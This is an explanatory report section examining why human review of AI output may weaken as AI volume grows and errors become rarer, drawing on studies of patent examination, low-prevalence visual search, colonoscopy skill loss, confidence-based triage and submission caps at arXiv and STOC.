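In the last section, reviewers had a fixed amount of work to check. AI tools now produce more and make fewer mistakes, and some researchers argue that this will weaken human review. They reason that output grows faster than reviewers' hours, errors become rarer and harder to see, people miss a larger share of rare errors, and reviewers lose practice.

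### Output and reviewers' hours

The evidence of growing volume is strongest where anyone can submit work. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites a study of more than two million preprints in which authors who adopted language models increased their output by 24% to 89%, depending on field and background. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times November's total, and the trade press linked the surge to AI drafting. Most developers surveyed about coding agents said that line-by-line review cannot keep up.

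Reviewers seem to do worse when they have less time per item. Naito describes research on patent examiners who got fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less valid on average.

Naito models this problem with the inequality V × L ≤ C. V is the number of outputs, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available. If the load (V × L) grows by a constant percentage each year and capacity grows by a fixed amount, the load eventually exceeds capacity. When capacity doesn't grow at all, the time until then is:

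years = ln(capacity ÷ current load) ÷ ln(1 + growth rate)

If an institution has twice the capacity it needs and its load grows by 30% a year, the load will exceed capacity in 2.6 years. Doubling its staff adds 2.6 years. Cutting growth to 15% almost doubles the remaining time. Naito concludes that slowing the growth of submissions has a more lasting effect than hiring.

The mathematics is sound, but Naito did not estimate these numbers for any real institution. The model also applies only where an institution can't control how much work arrives, as at patent offices, courts and journals, whereas a company can draft fewer messages. Reviewers with better tools might also get faster, and if their capacity grows by the same percentage as the load, they never fall behind. Naito replies that people must verify any AI that checks other AI. But that work doesn't have to grow with volume, because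 the 300 or so clean audits mentioned earlier are enough whether the system produces 10,000 outputs or a million.

### Rarer errors that are harder to see

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34. In one of its failures, it used formulas for a five-dimensional spacetime in a four-dimensional problem, which an expert would probably notice at once. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46, and its mistakes were subtler. In one, it took the starting data from a relevant paper instead of from the question. These are only a few errors from one test, but they suggest that a better model's remaining errors may take more effort to find.

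The evidence that people miss rare errors comes mostly from visual search, such as looking for weapons in baggage scans. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that the share of targets people miss can rise from 10% to 30–40% or more just because targets become rarer. They combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people required much stronger evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. People's ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Rarity affected professionals about as much as novices.

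Smaller studies found larger effects, so publication bias may have inflated the average. Most studies compared targets that appeared about half the time with targets that appeared 2% to 5% of the time, and few tested rates below 1%. The shift grew by about 0.054 standard deviations for each percentage point of difference. If that pattern continued, a fall in the error rate from 5% to 0.5% would add only about 0.24 standard deviations, though the effect could be steeper at very low rates. Reading a letter for an unknown mistake also differs from searching an image for a known kind of object.

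Feedback after every image made the shift larger, probably because nearly all of it confirmed that nothing was there. This complicates the case for giving reviewers more feedback. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes experiments with seven possible remedies, including working in pairs and forcing people to answer more slowly. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, between longer periods without feedback, helped people find more of the rare targets, and they also increased false alarms. If the same is true of reviewing text, companies may do better to plant errors in short, dense batches than to scatter a few through the day.

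Mind wandering may explain much of why people miss rare targets more often. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, participants said whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the rarity effect. The researchers could randomly assign how often the T appeared but not whether people's minds wandered, so the cause is less certain than the title suggests. If mind wandering is the cause, shorter review sessions could help.

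### Loss of practice

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. Before the centres introduced AI to help detect growths, the doctors found adenomas, which can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of examinations done without AI.

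*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt that the doctors in the study lost skill. The patients examined before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection. The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, although one would expect both to fall if the doctors had lost skill. The study covered only three months on each side of the change.

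Randomised experiments have mostly tested learning, not the loss of an established skill. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems, and those who had been able to ask an AI for answers did worse and gave up more readily once they had to work alone. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites a trial with 211 people in which access to an AI assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were concentrated among people who asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had access. A reviewer who only approves finished drafts seems closer to that second group.

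*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a better test. An organisation would introduce a checking tool to its teams in random order, track how well people work without it, and give some people, chosen at random, training to replace the lost practice. For now, the premise that people lose skill is the least certain of the four.

### What a caught error costs

Suppose the company's AI improves from 5% errors to 0.5%, its volume rises tenfold and its reviewers' catch rate halves. The halving is an assumption, because the visual search studies don't show how much the catch rate would fall.

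| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong messages | 500 | 500 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 30% |
| Errors caught | 300 | 150 |
| Errors that get through | 200 | 350 |
| Share of messages with an uncaught error | 2% | 0.35% |
| Review time at 30 seconds each | 83 hours | 833 hours |
| Review time per caught error | 17 minutes | 5 hours 33 minutes |

Total harm rises by 75% if the average loss per uncaught error stays the same, although each recipient is much safer than before. The increase depends on what share of errors reviewers caught at the start. Three times as many errors would get through if the catch rate fell from 80% to 40%, but only an eighth more if it fell from 20% to 10%.

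At £30 an hour, the cost of catching one error rises from about £8 to £167. An uncaught error caused an average loss of £50 in the first version of this example, so reading every message would no longer be worth the money. Reviewers who kept to the original 83 hours would have three seconds for each message.

Lijo derives a threshold below which checking doesn't pay:

error rate = average time to find an error ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of repairing a caught one)

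If finding an error takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10 and dealing with a missed one takes 600, the threshold error rate is about 0.85%. Below that rate, it is sensible to stop checking. Above it, in Lijo's model, people who know the true error rate check less as the AI improves, so they save time but miss just as many errors.

The pay needed to keep people vigilant also rises sharply as errors become rarer, according to research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. If the company paid reviewers only for the errors they caught, it would have to offer £167 per error instead of £8 to cover the same time. Bastani and Cachon argue that some organisations may rationally choose less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

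### Sending people only the doubtful cases

Companies can review fewer outputs if an AI system's stated confidence is a good guide to which ones are wrong. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems on 750 audits of patient records, with questions such as whether a patient had developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Under their policy, any answer below a chosen confidence level would go to a clinician.

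Without human review, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet's, because Sonnet's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five different levels of confidence and met the target only if people reviewed every case.

No clinicians reviewed these cases, so Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. If reviewers were right only 80% of the time, the shares would rise to 68.8% and 41.6%. Under the 90% assumption, no amount of review could raise reliability above 90%. To reach a target of 85% reliability, people would have to review more than 90% of each system's cases.

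Selecting doubtful cases also makes errors more common in what reviewers read. Suppose 5,000 of the company's 100,000 messages contain 300 of its 500 errors. Reviewers who read only those 5,000 would find an error in 6% of them, instead of 0.5%. If that restored their catch rate to 60%, they would catch 180 errors in 42 hours, compared with 150 in 833 hours by reading every message. The 200 errors in the other 95,000 messages would go out unreviewed.

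### When the system is better than its reviewer

Review can also fail because the reviewer is wrong and the system is right. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone when people were the better of the two, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Those experiments predate today's models, but some newer work shows the same pattern. In the trial with 70 clinicians described earlier, the AI alone outscored the clinicians who used it.

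Suppose a system and a reviewer answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the system is right 98% of the time and the reviewer 90%. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 116 questions. The system is right on 98 of these and the reviewer on 18, so a reviewer who always overrules the system cuts accuracy from 98% to 90%. But checking the 116 disagreements against a reliable source could correct 18 of the system's 20 errors. A reviewer who is less accurate than the system can still be good at finding doubtful answers, provided that someone else or other evidence settles them.

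Something similar happened in TheoPhysEval. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best system, solved 49 of the 50 problems, but Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found that Astra was right and the experts' solutions contained subtle mistakes. A reviewer with the final say and no time to look again would have replaced correct answers with wrong ones. The disagreements were still useful because they exposed the experts' mistakes. Chandra and colleagues also think physicists still need to choose which questions are worth asking, so a person who is worse at the calculation may be better at judging whether it matters.

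Leaving aside reviewers' time, review adds harm when false alarms cost more than the caught errors would have:

(1 − error rate) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm > error rate × catch rate × cost of a missed error

With 100,000 messages, an error rate of 0.5% and a catch rate of 30%, reviewers catch 150 errors and prevent £7,500 of harm at £50 each. If they also spoil 1% of the correct messages, the 995 false alarms cost £9,950 at £10 each, more than the harm prevented. However, false alarms usually become less common as the targets people are looking for become rarer. If the false-alarm rate halved to 0.5%, false alarms would cost about £4,975 and review would prevent more harm than it caused, before counting the 833 hours of review time.

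### Limits on submissions

Some institutions now restrict what reaches their reviewers. Since 1 October 2026, the preprint site arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), calls the cap a stopgap and reports that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. Submissions rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to judge the cap, and submissions might have risen further without it. But a limit per person doesn't stop more people from submitting.

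A cap also encourages authors to put more into each paper, which then takes longer to review. Naito therefore proposes also scoring submissions on countable features such as pages and references, setting a fixed limit on reviewers' hours, and requiring extra steps from people who submit unusually large or numerous works. In simulations with assumed figures, combining the cap with the score delayed overload by a median of three years compared with hiring alone. This advantage disappeared in most simulations if authors learned to evade the score within about six years. People who can't easily meet the extra requirements, such as some disabled applicants, would bear much of the burden.

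STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted experimental rules for 2027. Each submission must include a video in which an author explains the work. Each author may submit at most five papers, and submissions are public and show their authors' names. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

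A video is some evidence that an author understands the paper, which polished text no longer provides. It is weaker evidence that the paper is correct, because an author can sincerely explain a false proof. Despite the rules, submissions roughly doubled, from about 800 at each of the two previous editions to 1,665 on the conference's public list in November 2026. If each video lasted ten minutes, watching them all would take about 278 hours.
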